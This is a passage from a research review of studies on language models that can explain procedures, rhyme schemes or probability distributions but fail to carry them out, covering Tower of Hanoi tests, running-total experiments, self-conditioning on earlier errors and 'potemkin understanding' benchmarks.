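In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a steep fall of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write long chains of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Models began to fail at around 8 disks, and beyond some size each model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of their token allowance left.

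Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size in both the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers. This surprised the researchers, because devising a solution should take much more computation than following one. They took the result as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps.

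Sinha and colleagues explain the same result differently. They argue that the models must already have had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong, so supplying it could not help. This is a fair reading, but the result also fits Zhang's view, because supplying the algorithm would make no difference if instructions never affected execution.

The position of the first mistake is more informative. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that make up the entire shortest 10-disk solution, so if Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. It can't have failed because it didn't know those moves. A constant error rate doesn't explain the difference either, because the first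 mistake would then come at about the same place in both puzzles. Unless the difference is due to chance, which 25 attempts are too few to rule out, the stated size of the puzzle changed how Claude approached it.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Lawsen argued that models cut their answers short because the list of moves is so long, and one model's output had included this explanation. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote one with "very high accuracy". Lawsen also pointed to a flaw in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which clients and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be left with another client's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has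 no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for not solving versions that cannot be solved.

Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the comment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors and was alarmed by how far it had spread. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire". That is a good reason not to cite the comment as an authority, but each of its points can still be judged on its merits. The claim about River Crossing is a mathematical fact. The result for the program, according to a footnote, rests on too few trials for a strong statistical conclusion.

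The comment's own figures weaken its argument about length. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution, but most models collapsed before 9 disks. Lawsen suggests that models stop well before they have to, and some may, but stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves in the middle of a list.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested these points with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten attempts per puzzle. To remove output length as a factor, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

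When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It did much worse with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three.

Asking for a few moves at a time rules out the output limit as the whole explanation. But all 255 moves still have to be right, and each request may be harder, because a model that starts from the middle of a solution has to work out how far it has got, which is partly planning. The success with 100 pairs in the river-crossing puzzle shows that the number of moves isn't what matters most. When the boat holds four, one pair can ferry all the others over in turn, so the model only has to repeat a simple pattern. In the Tower of Hanoi, the right move depends on where all the disks are.

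### What a correct program shows

The program for 15 disks is the most striking evidence that the models had the knowledge. The full solution has 32,767 moves and would take more than 300,000 tokens to write out, by the comment's estimate, but the method can be described in one sentence. To move a stack, one moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

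A program that does this describes the procedure, and it is harder to get right than an explanation in English because a vague or slightly wrong instruction would make it fail. It therefore supports the claim that the model's knowledge is intact, but it isn't evidence that the model can carry out the procedure, because the computer makes all the moves. A model that writes a perfect program and then goes wrong on the fiftieth move when making the moves itself is still a clear case of the gap between describing and doing.

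This program is limited evidence even of knowledge, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model may have memorised the solution. A better test would be to change the rules of the puzzle and ask the model for a new program.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, objects to testing the model on its own. The Decoder quotes Chan's argument that a model with a code interpreter can certainly solve the puzzle, and that chatbots usually come with one. That is right for someone who needs the puzzle solved, but adding a computer doesn't show what the model itself does with its own description, which is where the gap lies.

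Chan also attributes the shorter reasoning on large puzzles to good judgement, arguing that the models recognise that writing out thousands of moves by hand is a poor method. The experiment with Gemini counts against this, because the model's reasoning per request became shorter on the largest puzzles even when each request was for only a few moves.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much models gain from handing execution to tools. It generated new problems of 44 kinds, from arithmetic to Sudoku, each small enough for the answer to fit within the model's output limit. Without tools, the overall accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, fell by 16.81 percent, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano fell by 43.95 percent. These losses fit the view that models, especially small ones, know more procedures than they can carry out. But a program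 can also search through possibilities until it finds an answer, so some of the loss may come from problems that the models did not know how to solve by hand.

### A running total with the plan supplied

Puzzles require both planning and execution, but Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or prior knowledge. The prompt supplies the knowledge in a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The researcher supplies the plan by sending one word per turn, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

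The researchers gave this task to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 words without an error. By the horizon formula, a constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent would produce that result, which is noticeably lower than the model's accuracy on the first word. The models' accuracy per step fell as they went on. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task requires no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

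The models remained nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly. The full task, which combines looking up and keeping the total, was harder than any of these. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from October 2026, reports a similar result for Qwen3 models. Inserting extra blocks of text into the context damaged a counter that the model had to update at every step far more than it damaged the processing of the current item.

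This experiment is the best support for the view in its original form, because the models could do every part of the task and failed only when they had to keep doing the parts together. A follower of Ryle could still object that keeping track is part of knowing how to add up a long list, so a model that can't do it lacks some of the know-how. Sinha and colleagues define knowledge as information, so by their definition the failure is one of execution. The experiment shows where the models fail, but whether they lack knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined.

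### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall during a long task because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically produce a new one.

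Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers raised the share of wrong replies in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the errors increased.

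Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on text prediction. A transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another, and a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will tend to supply one. If they are right, the model can still add, but whether it does so correctly depends partly on the transcript.

The effect may extend beyond sums. The researchers read labelled failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks, covering household tasks in a simulated home, online shopping and general research questions. Depending on the benchmark, 20 to 48 percent of the failures looked like self-conditioning, such as an agent repeatedly rewording the same useless search. The researchers concede that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

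### What reasoning repaired

Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because the training rewards success more than plausible continuation, or because the models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since models that do not reason in this way also improved when the researchers cut off the older part of the conversation.

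Other remedies were less effective. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Telling models to recheck the total each time helped some of them early on, but the checks used up the context and introduced new mistakes. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

Sinha and colleagues also sent whole lists of words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried could manage more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. The results with reasoning were far better:

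| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy (Sinha and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

These numbers use an 80 percent threshold, so the horizons would be longer at 50 percent. If the formula's assumptions held, Claude's 432 steps would become about 1,340, and GPT-5's 2,176 would become about 6,760. GPT-5's error rate would then be roughly one in every 10,000 steps.

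DeepSeek-R1's gain over DeepSeek-V3 doesn't establish that V3 already had the knowledge, because R1, the reasoning version of V3, had further training that may have taught it new skills. Stronger evidence comes from prompting for a chain of thought, which lengthened the horizon of models whose weights stayed the same. The test is limited, however, because a sum can be broken into parts and added in any order, which is easier than a task where each step needs the result of the last. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated it with chains of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply. Without reasoning, even the largest models failed with two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

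If models are reliable over short stretches, another remedy is to keep the stretches short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model behaves better with a short context than with a long one. In the proposed procedure, the model summarizes its progress before its performance degrades, then continues from the summary. The argument is that this should improve long reasoning without changing the model's weights, which is close to saying that the model already had the knowledge.

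### Checking every step

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the model went wrong. For *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) wrote arithmetic procedures in which every intermediate value can be checked. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and each later line computes a new value by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two earlier ones. The model has to return the last value. They tested 15 openly available models, from 1.5 billion to about 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 of these procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on procedures of 5 steps to 20 percent on procedures of 95.

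Large numbers explain only part of this. When all the values in a procedure stayed below 100, accuracy still fell with length, from 59.6 to 33.6 percent. Average accuracy was also 23.85 percentage points lower when steps could use values from up to seven steps back than in the simplest version, where each step uses the value from the step before. The operations were of the same kind, but the model also had to find the right earlier value.

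For the ten models that usually showed their work, Panda and colleagues checked each value against the result of applying the instruction to the model's own earlier values. On average, 88.8 percent of the steps in a 5-step procedure came before the first error, compared with 28.4 percent in a 95-step procedure, though the number of correct steps before that error rose from about 4 to about 27. A constant error rate of 4 percent per step would give shares of about 89 and 25 percent, so the fall in this measure is close to what we would expect if the error rate stayed the same throughout the procedure.

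The kind of error did change as the procedures got longer. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake at every length, but the share of first mistakes that involved using the wrong variable, swapping two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5 to 36.3 percent. This agrees with the running-total experiment, where looking up and adding were easy but keeping track was hard.

On longer procedures, models more often wrote out fewer steps than the prompt required or never gave a readable answer, and these failures were not slips. Missing answers made up 28.8 percent of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43.1 percent at 95. For seven of the ten models, between 12 and 20 percent of problems had a correct final answer despite a wrong step along the way, so a correct result does not prove that the model followed the procedure.

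The overall averages are a poor guide to how many steps any one model can carry out. An accuracy of 63 percent over 5 steps implies about 91 percent per step. At that rate almost no 95-step procedure would succeed, yet 20 percent did. The average combines models that were nearly always wrong, even on the shortest procedures, with others that could carry out long ones. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so their figures are weak evidence of the best performance available.

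### Failures that length cannot explain

The horizon formula applies only to tasks with many steps. It cannot account for the 9.11 error, which appeared or disappeared depending on the prompt's layout, or for GPT-4o's identical draws from the 70/30 distribution, because each of those answers took very few steps. Some models also state which option is better and then choose a different one, even though the choice involves no long procedure.

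A defender of the view can still call these failures of execution, since the models could state the right method or the right proportions. But the label explains much less here than it does for a long sum, where it comes with a measurable error rate and a prediction of how failures will grow. For a single choice, it means only that the model did not do what it described. An error that recurs every time in the same layout also differs from an occasional slip, since asking again will not get rid of it.

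### Longer tasks in 2026

In the study by Panda and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b lost more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. It often answered early, without writing out the steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) show how much further the same model can get when it takes the steps one at a time. They had it calculate MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character code by mixing four numbers over 64 rounds. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order 196 times and pass on the exact numbers, because one wrong digit would almost certainly ruin the result.

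On the better of two hosting services, 34 sessions produced a code, and 21 of the codes were correct. That 62 percent success rate implies about 99.75 percent accuracy per call if errors were independent. Another 71 sessions produced no code. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate to 20 percent, but that is probably too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and also did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three attempts at each calculation. The pair could still complete the whole procedure, and when it failed, it was usually because the first copy had passed on a wrong number.

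Success depended on whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, the same model with the same prompt and input almost always failed. Putting the same reasoning text elsewhere in the conversation didn't help, and those runs usually broke down within the first 24 calls. Missing knowledge cannot explain this difference. The reasoning models in the running-total task had managed without their earlier reasoning, probably because they could add up the words again from the start. Redoing dozens of rounds of MD5 is much less practical.

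Some of the errors followed a pattern. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. If the model slipped independently at each step, it would not keep skipping the same block, so part of what looks like unreliable execution may be a systematic fault in how the model follows a repeated procedure.

METR provides a broader measure for the strongest models. It estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) cites METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the human time, the formula implies that the error rate per step has recently halved about every four months. But METR's tasks also require planning and knowledge, so some of the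 improvement may come from those rather than from fewer execution errors.

Performance still declines with length in late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which each mechanical event must set off the next. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around 5 stages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined more gradually, as did Fable 5.1 when run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. By 13 stages, both had fallen to about a fifth of their scores on short chains. The models also have to design the scenes, so the benchmark tests execution less cleanly than keeping a running total does.

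Models still fail to carry out some long procedures that they can describe, but the failures now occur on longer and harder tasks. In 2025, models without written reasoning lost track of a sum after a few numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add up more than two thousand numbers. The leading models of 2026 still get worse as the chain of steps grows, but how quickly also depends on the software they work in. In *ExeWorldBench*, GPT-6 Astra held up best when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding program. Its score there remained fairly stable on chains where it lost most of its score without the program.

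## The view that a correct explanation does not show understanding

Both explanations so far treat a model's correct description as evidence of real competence, either a separate skill of explaining or sound knowledge that the model fails to apply. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a good explanation is evidence of understanding in people only because people get things wrong in a limited number of ways. If models get things wrong in other ways, the same explanation is much weaker evidence that they understand.

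*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) points out that we can rarely watch a doctor or a pilot in enough situations to know how robust their competence is. Looking for understanding is a quicker way to find out, and we rely on explanations because a person who explains something well usually understands it. This shortcut works only as long as the ability to explain something comes with competence at it.

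### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting cases. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people might hold, and F_l contains every interpretation that language models might hold.

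A keystone is a minimal set of strings S that singles out the correct interpretation f* among the human interpretations F_h. If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A haiku should have lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people get this rule wrong in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three lines will do. A single 5-8-5 poem is then enough to test whether someone knows the rule, because only a person who knows it will reject the poem. Now suppose a model applies the right rule to poems about nature but accepts any three lines on other subjects. If the test poem is about nature, the model will pass even though it accepts incorrect haiku on every other subject.

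A model has potemkin understanding when its interpretation f agrees with f* on the whole keystone but f ≠ f*. Each string it gets wrong is a potemkin, named after the fake villages that looked like real settlements from the front. Tests designed for people are therefore valid for models if F_l = F_h, or under the weaker condition that no model holds a wrong interpretation that passes the keystone. But passing the keystone can't establish either condition.

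Exam scores are still informative under this argument, because a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on more questions of the same sort. But without further evidence, the score doesn't show how well the model will do on other tasks, which are usually the reason for giving the exam.

In the main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

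Here the explanation is the keystone, and GPT-4o agrees with f* on it. GPT-4o offers the completed poem as ABAB, which in effect gives it a 1, while f* gives it a 0, so the poem is a potemkin. But GPT-4o's last answer shows that it can tell the words don't rhyme, so it ought to give the poem a 0 too. The definition assumes that each model has a single function f, and no single function fits all of GPT-4o's answers.

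The example also supports the view less than it first appears to. The model seems to have the relevant knowledge, since it can state the rule and recognise that its own word breaks it. This suggests a failure of execution. Yet the task required only one word, so an accumulation of small errors can't be the cause. Queloz and Beckmann interpret the example as showing real capacities that the model has not integrated, rather than an illusion of understanding.

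### How often models misapply what they define

To measure how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Of the 224 definitions the models wrote, 94.2 percent were correct.

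When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong, which is the same measure as the gap in the paired test.

The classification rate is on a different scale. Since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means chance. Their overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified about 28 percent of the examples. The rates for generating and editing, both 0.40 overall, are plain shares of wrong answers. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 for classification overall, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

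The overall figures conceal large differences between subjects. The first three rows below average the seven models' rates.

| Potemkin rate (Mancoridis and colleagues) | Classify (1 = chance) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Overall, as published | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

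### Problems with the test

The researchers graded the definitions themselves, because some of the concepts require specialised knowledge. For a Shakespearean sonnet, they checked that the definition gave both the rhyme scheme and the metre. Lenient grading would inflate the potemkin rate, since a model with a slightly wrong definition should be expected to misapply the concept.

Flaws in definitions are easy to miss. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice subtle changes that make a definition wrong. All the models missed 69 of these changes, 62 of them structural, such as leaving out a phrase. The researchers say people would find such subtleties difficult too. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing part of one definition in its own reasoning and then rated the incomplete version correct. A human grader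 who knows the subject could easily do the same.

A more basic objection is that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding even in people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams without learning to apply them. Ryle's chess player, who recites maxims but plays stupidly, is the same kind of case.

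Research on mathematics teaching supports the objection. Srinivas, Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing the Role of Language*, cite Vinner's argument that students usually reason from a personal mental image of a concept rather than from the definition they learned. *Concept Image*, an essay on the same research, reports that Tall and Vinner's calculus study found four students who could give a correct formal definition, three of whom applied it to the problems. Four students are too few to estimate a rate. But if some people can define a concept and then misapply it, the definition isn't a keystone by the researchers' own criterion, and a model that does the same may be failing in a human way.

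Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a further analysis, they counted a model as passing the keystone only if it had also classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether it got ten more right. The share of concepts on which models succeeded rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra examples. They call the improvement modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. If errors were independent, a model that answered about 91 percent of questions correctly would meet it only 40 percent of the time, and many teachers would accept that accuracy as understanding.

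The study most needs a group of people who take the same test. Without one, the claim that no human would give these combinations of answers rests on selected examples. Some are persuasive. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together exceed the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would do. It is hard to imagine a person who understood the rule making that mistake, but a few such cases can't show how many of the other failures are equally strange. A fair comparison would also require similar conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that people in such studies often get instructions and practice trials that models do not.

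### Hard tasks and doubtful labels

Some of the application tasks required much more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to write a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, or a game whose equilibrium has a player choosing one action with a stated probability. Someone who understands equilibrium could still get the algebra wrong. Two models failed every generation task in this subject, but each had at most nine. For literary techniques, the prompt combined a theme, a required word and a restriction on form, such as using no adjectives, so a good example of the technique could still break an unrelated rule.

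For psychological biases, the main worry is the labels. Three psychologists judged whether each of 40 posts from a Reddit forum, where people ask whether they are overreacting, showed a given bias, and the majority decided. The models did worst at classifying these posts but best at writing examples of the same biases, which psychologists also judged. Writing an example is easier because the model can choose an obvious one, but a model that lacked the concept should still struggle with both tasks. Some of the supposed errors probably come from posts that experts could reasonably read either way.

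Unequal difficulty is a problem in other benchmarks too. *KLEAR* (2026) reports that three Korean models' accuracy fell from 88.5 to 60.0 percent as exam questions demanded more application. But the more applied questions also drew on different knowledge, so the paper introduces new sets of questions that vary the application while keeping the knowledge the same. Mancoridis and colleagues kept the concept the same across tasks, but the arithmetic, writing constraints and ambiguity varied.

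The LessWrong post also accuses the researchers of doubling error rates to make them look bigger. The doubling makes the tables harder to read, but it adjusts for guessing on questions where a guess is right half the time. The post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers never doubled, so its figure of 20 percent for those tasks should be 40 percent.

### Do models agree with themselves?

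A model that fails to apply a concept might have a wrong but consistent interpretation of it, like a person who thinks haiku have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it might have no stable interpretation at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five genuine and five false examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether each example was genuine. This test needs no outside grader, so it avoids the problem of doubtful labels.

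They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so that 0 means full agreement and 1 means chance. The average incoherence was 0.22, or disagreement on about 11 percent of examples. It ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The last two write out their reasoning before they answer, so severe incoherence is not a permanent feature of language models.

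Coherence didn't guarantee correct use, though. DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent with each other, but it failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. A disagreement between a model's answers also doesn't show which one was wrong. If a model writes a bad slant rhyme and then rejects it, it has made one mistake and caught it, which fits sound knowledge and faulty execution better than a lack of understanding.

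The researchers also used self-grading to test many more subjects automatically. They started with questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then graded the answers, and any grade other than the expected one counted as a failure. On average, the grades failed this test about 31 percent of the time, which is a rate of 0.62 on the doubled scale.

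In one case, a Claude model asked what relation two people are if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then graded the answer as wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the test misses every case where the model accepts a wrong answer. That reasoning establishes a minimum number of errors, but not of misunderstandings, because an arithmetic slip that the model later catches counts as much as a confused concept. The minimum share is the undoubled 31 percent, not the doubled figure. The automatic test also ranks models very differently from the incoherence test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent but had two of the three lowest rates on the automatic test, so the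 two tests can't both be measuring a single underlying lack of understanding.

### Retests on newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of the design with models from late 2025 and 2026. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They reversed the scale, so that 1 means full agreement between a model's output and its later judgement of that output, and 0 means chance. Agreement averaged 0.89 when models had to write a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had to write an invalid one. The mean of the two scores is equivalent to an incoherence of 0.22 on the original scale, the same as in 2025, although the concepts and most of the models are different.

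Agreement was much lower on other requests. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then choose something else when asked to solve the rewritten question. Agreement on that test averaged 0.40.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a particular concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern across models. Still, the result is a reason not to treat self-agreement as a measure of understanding, since a model can be consistently wrong.

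Models can also judge answers better than they produce them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers asked models to list all the acceptable answers to a question and, separately, to judge whether particular answers were acceptable. On the simplest tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing than on judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. Both models had a large gap on code. The researchers turned reasoning off and don't claim the gaps would persist with it on.

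The closest retest of the original design uses puzzles instead of dictionary concepts. In ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) added five tests of each puzzle's rule. The model had to write the rule as a program, recognise valid pairs of grids, produce a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

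The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 percent of the standard puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 percent. Some of this fall comes from requiring five passes, because the chances of failure add up over the tests as they do over the steps of a long procedure. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort.

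To check how much the variety of tests mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Giving it each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent when they gave it one kind of test five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared even if the kind of test had stayed the same, which suggests unreliable execution at least as much as a superficial understanding of the rule.

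They also found that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1 percent of the time. They present this as direct evidence of the potemkin pattern, but it proves little, because a wrong answer always disagrees with a correct rule. Agreement was possible only because a program counted as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own examples, even if it departed from the intended rule elsewhere.

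Their most useful result concerns the definitions, which models had to write as programs. This was one of the two hardest tests on the standard puzzles and the hardest on the new ones, where models succeeded 6 to 25 percent of the time. They worked backwards to a starting grid 29 to 71 percent of the time. The comparison is uneven, since each program had to work on many grids and each backwards solution on only one. But when a description has to be precise enough for a computer to run, models no longer describe nearly everything correctly and then fail to apply it, which removes much of the contrast that made the 2025 result striking.

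These problems weaken the measurements more than the general argument. A test that is efficient for people may be a poor test for models, and a good definition alone does not show that a model can use the concept. The evidence that models commonly misunderstand concepts in ways no person would is much weaker, and none of these retests covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Questions that divide the three views

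Under all three views, a model can explain something correctly and then get it wrong. But the views suggest different answers to four questions that experiments can address. The table gives the most natural answer under each view.

| Question | Describing and executing are separate | The knowledge is sound and execution fails | A correct explanation is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do describing and doing draw on the same knowledge? | No | Yes | A correct description cannot settle it |
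| Does training cause the gap? | Yes: text prediction never ties the explanation to the act | Partly: text prediction teaches models to continue their own mistakes | Leaves the cause open |
| Do reasoning or tools remove it? | They only work around it | Yes, if they make the steps reliable | Only for uses that someone has tested |
| Can a model tell which of its abilities are real? | Not from its explanations, which may misdescribe how it works | Often, since it can recognise its own errors | Its self-reports need checking like any other explanation |

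To answer the first question, researchers can change what a model knows about a procedure and see whether its description and its performance change together. For the second, they can compare a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it. If the base model can perform a task that the tuned model can only describe, post-training has damaged the performance. For the third, they can run the same model with and without written reasoning or tools, on tasks where the prompt already contains a correct description.

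Answering the fourth question requires predictions made before the attempt. GPT-4o identified that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme only after it had chosen the word. A model that could accurately predict its own performance would have given itself a low chance of completing the poem correctly before it tried, and a higher chance of explaining the rhyme scheme.

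## Describing a probability distribution and sampling from it

Sampling from a probability distribution can take a single token, so accumulated small errors can't explain why models fail at it.

Researchers usually score the result by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. For a model that always gives the same answer, the distance is 1 minus the target probability of that answer. Always answering A scores 0.3 against a 70/30 target, but always answering 3 scores 0.8 when five numbers should be equally likely, so the same behaviour can look mild or severe depending on the target. Even a perfect sampler that made 200 draws from the 70/30 target would miss it by about 0.03 on average because of chance.

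### Recognising a coin and flipping one

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested whether a model can recognise a distribution that it cannot sample from. They used eleven imaginary coins, whose probabilities of landing on 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A Python program flipped each coin 100 times. They then paired each set of flips with each of the eleven probabilities and asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, whether the two matched. The model reliably rejected the wrong probabilities, but it sometimes rejected the right one too, mostly when the count of 1s differed by chance from the expected number.

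Next, the model itself generated 100 flips for each coin, one per call, and judged them in the same way. It matched these flips to the right coin much less often, except for the coins that always or never land on 1, because its flips contained too many 1s. The model can't match flips to coins by copying, since it has to estimate a proportion from data, but estimating how many of 100 digits are 1s doesn't take deep knowledge.

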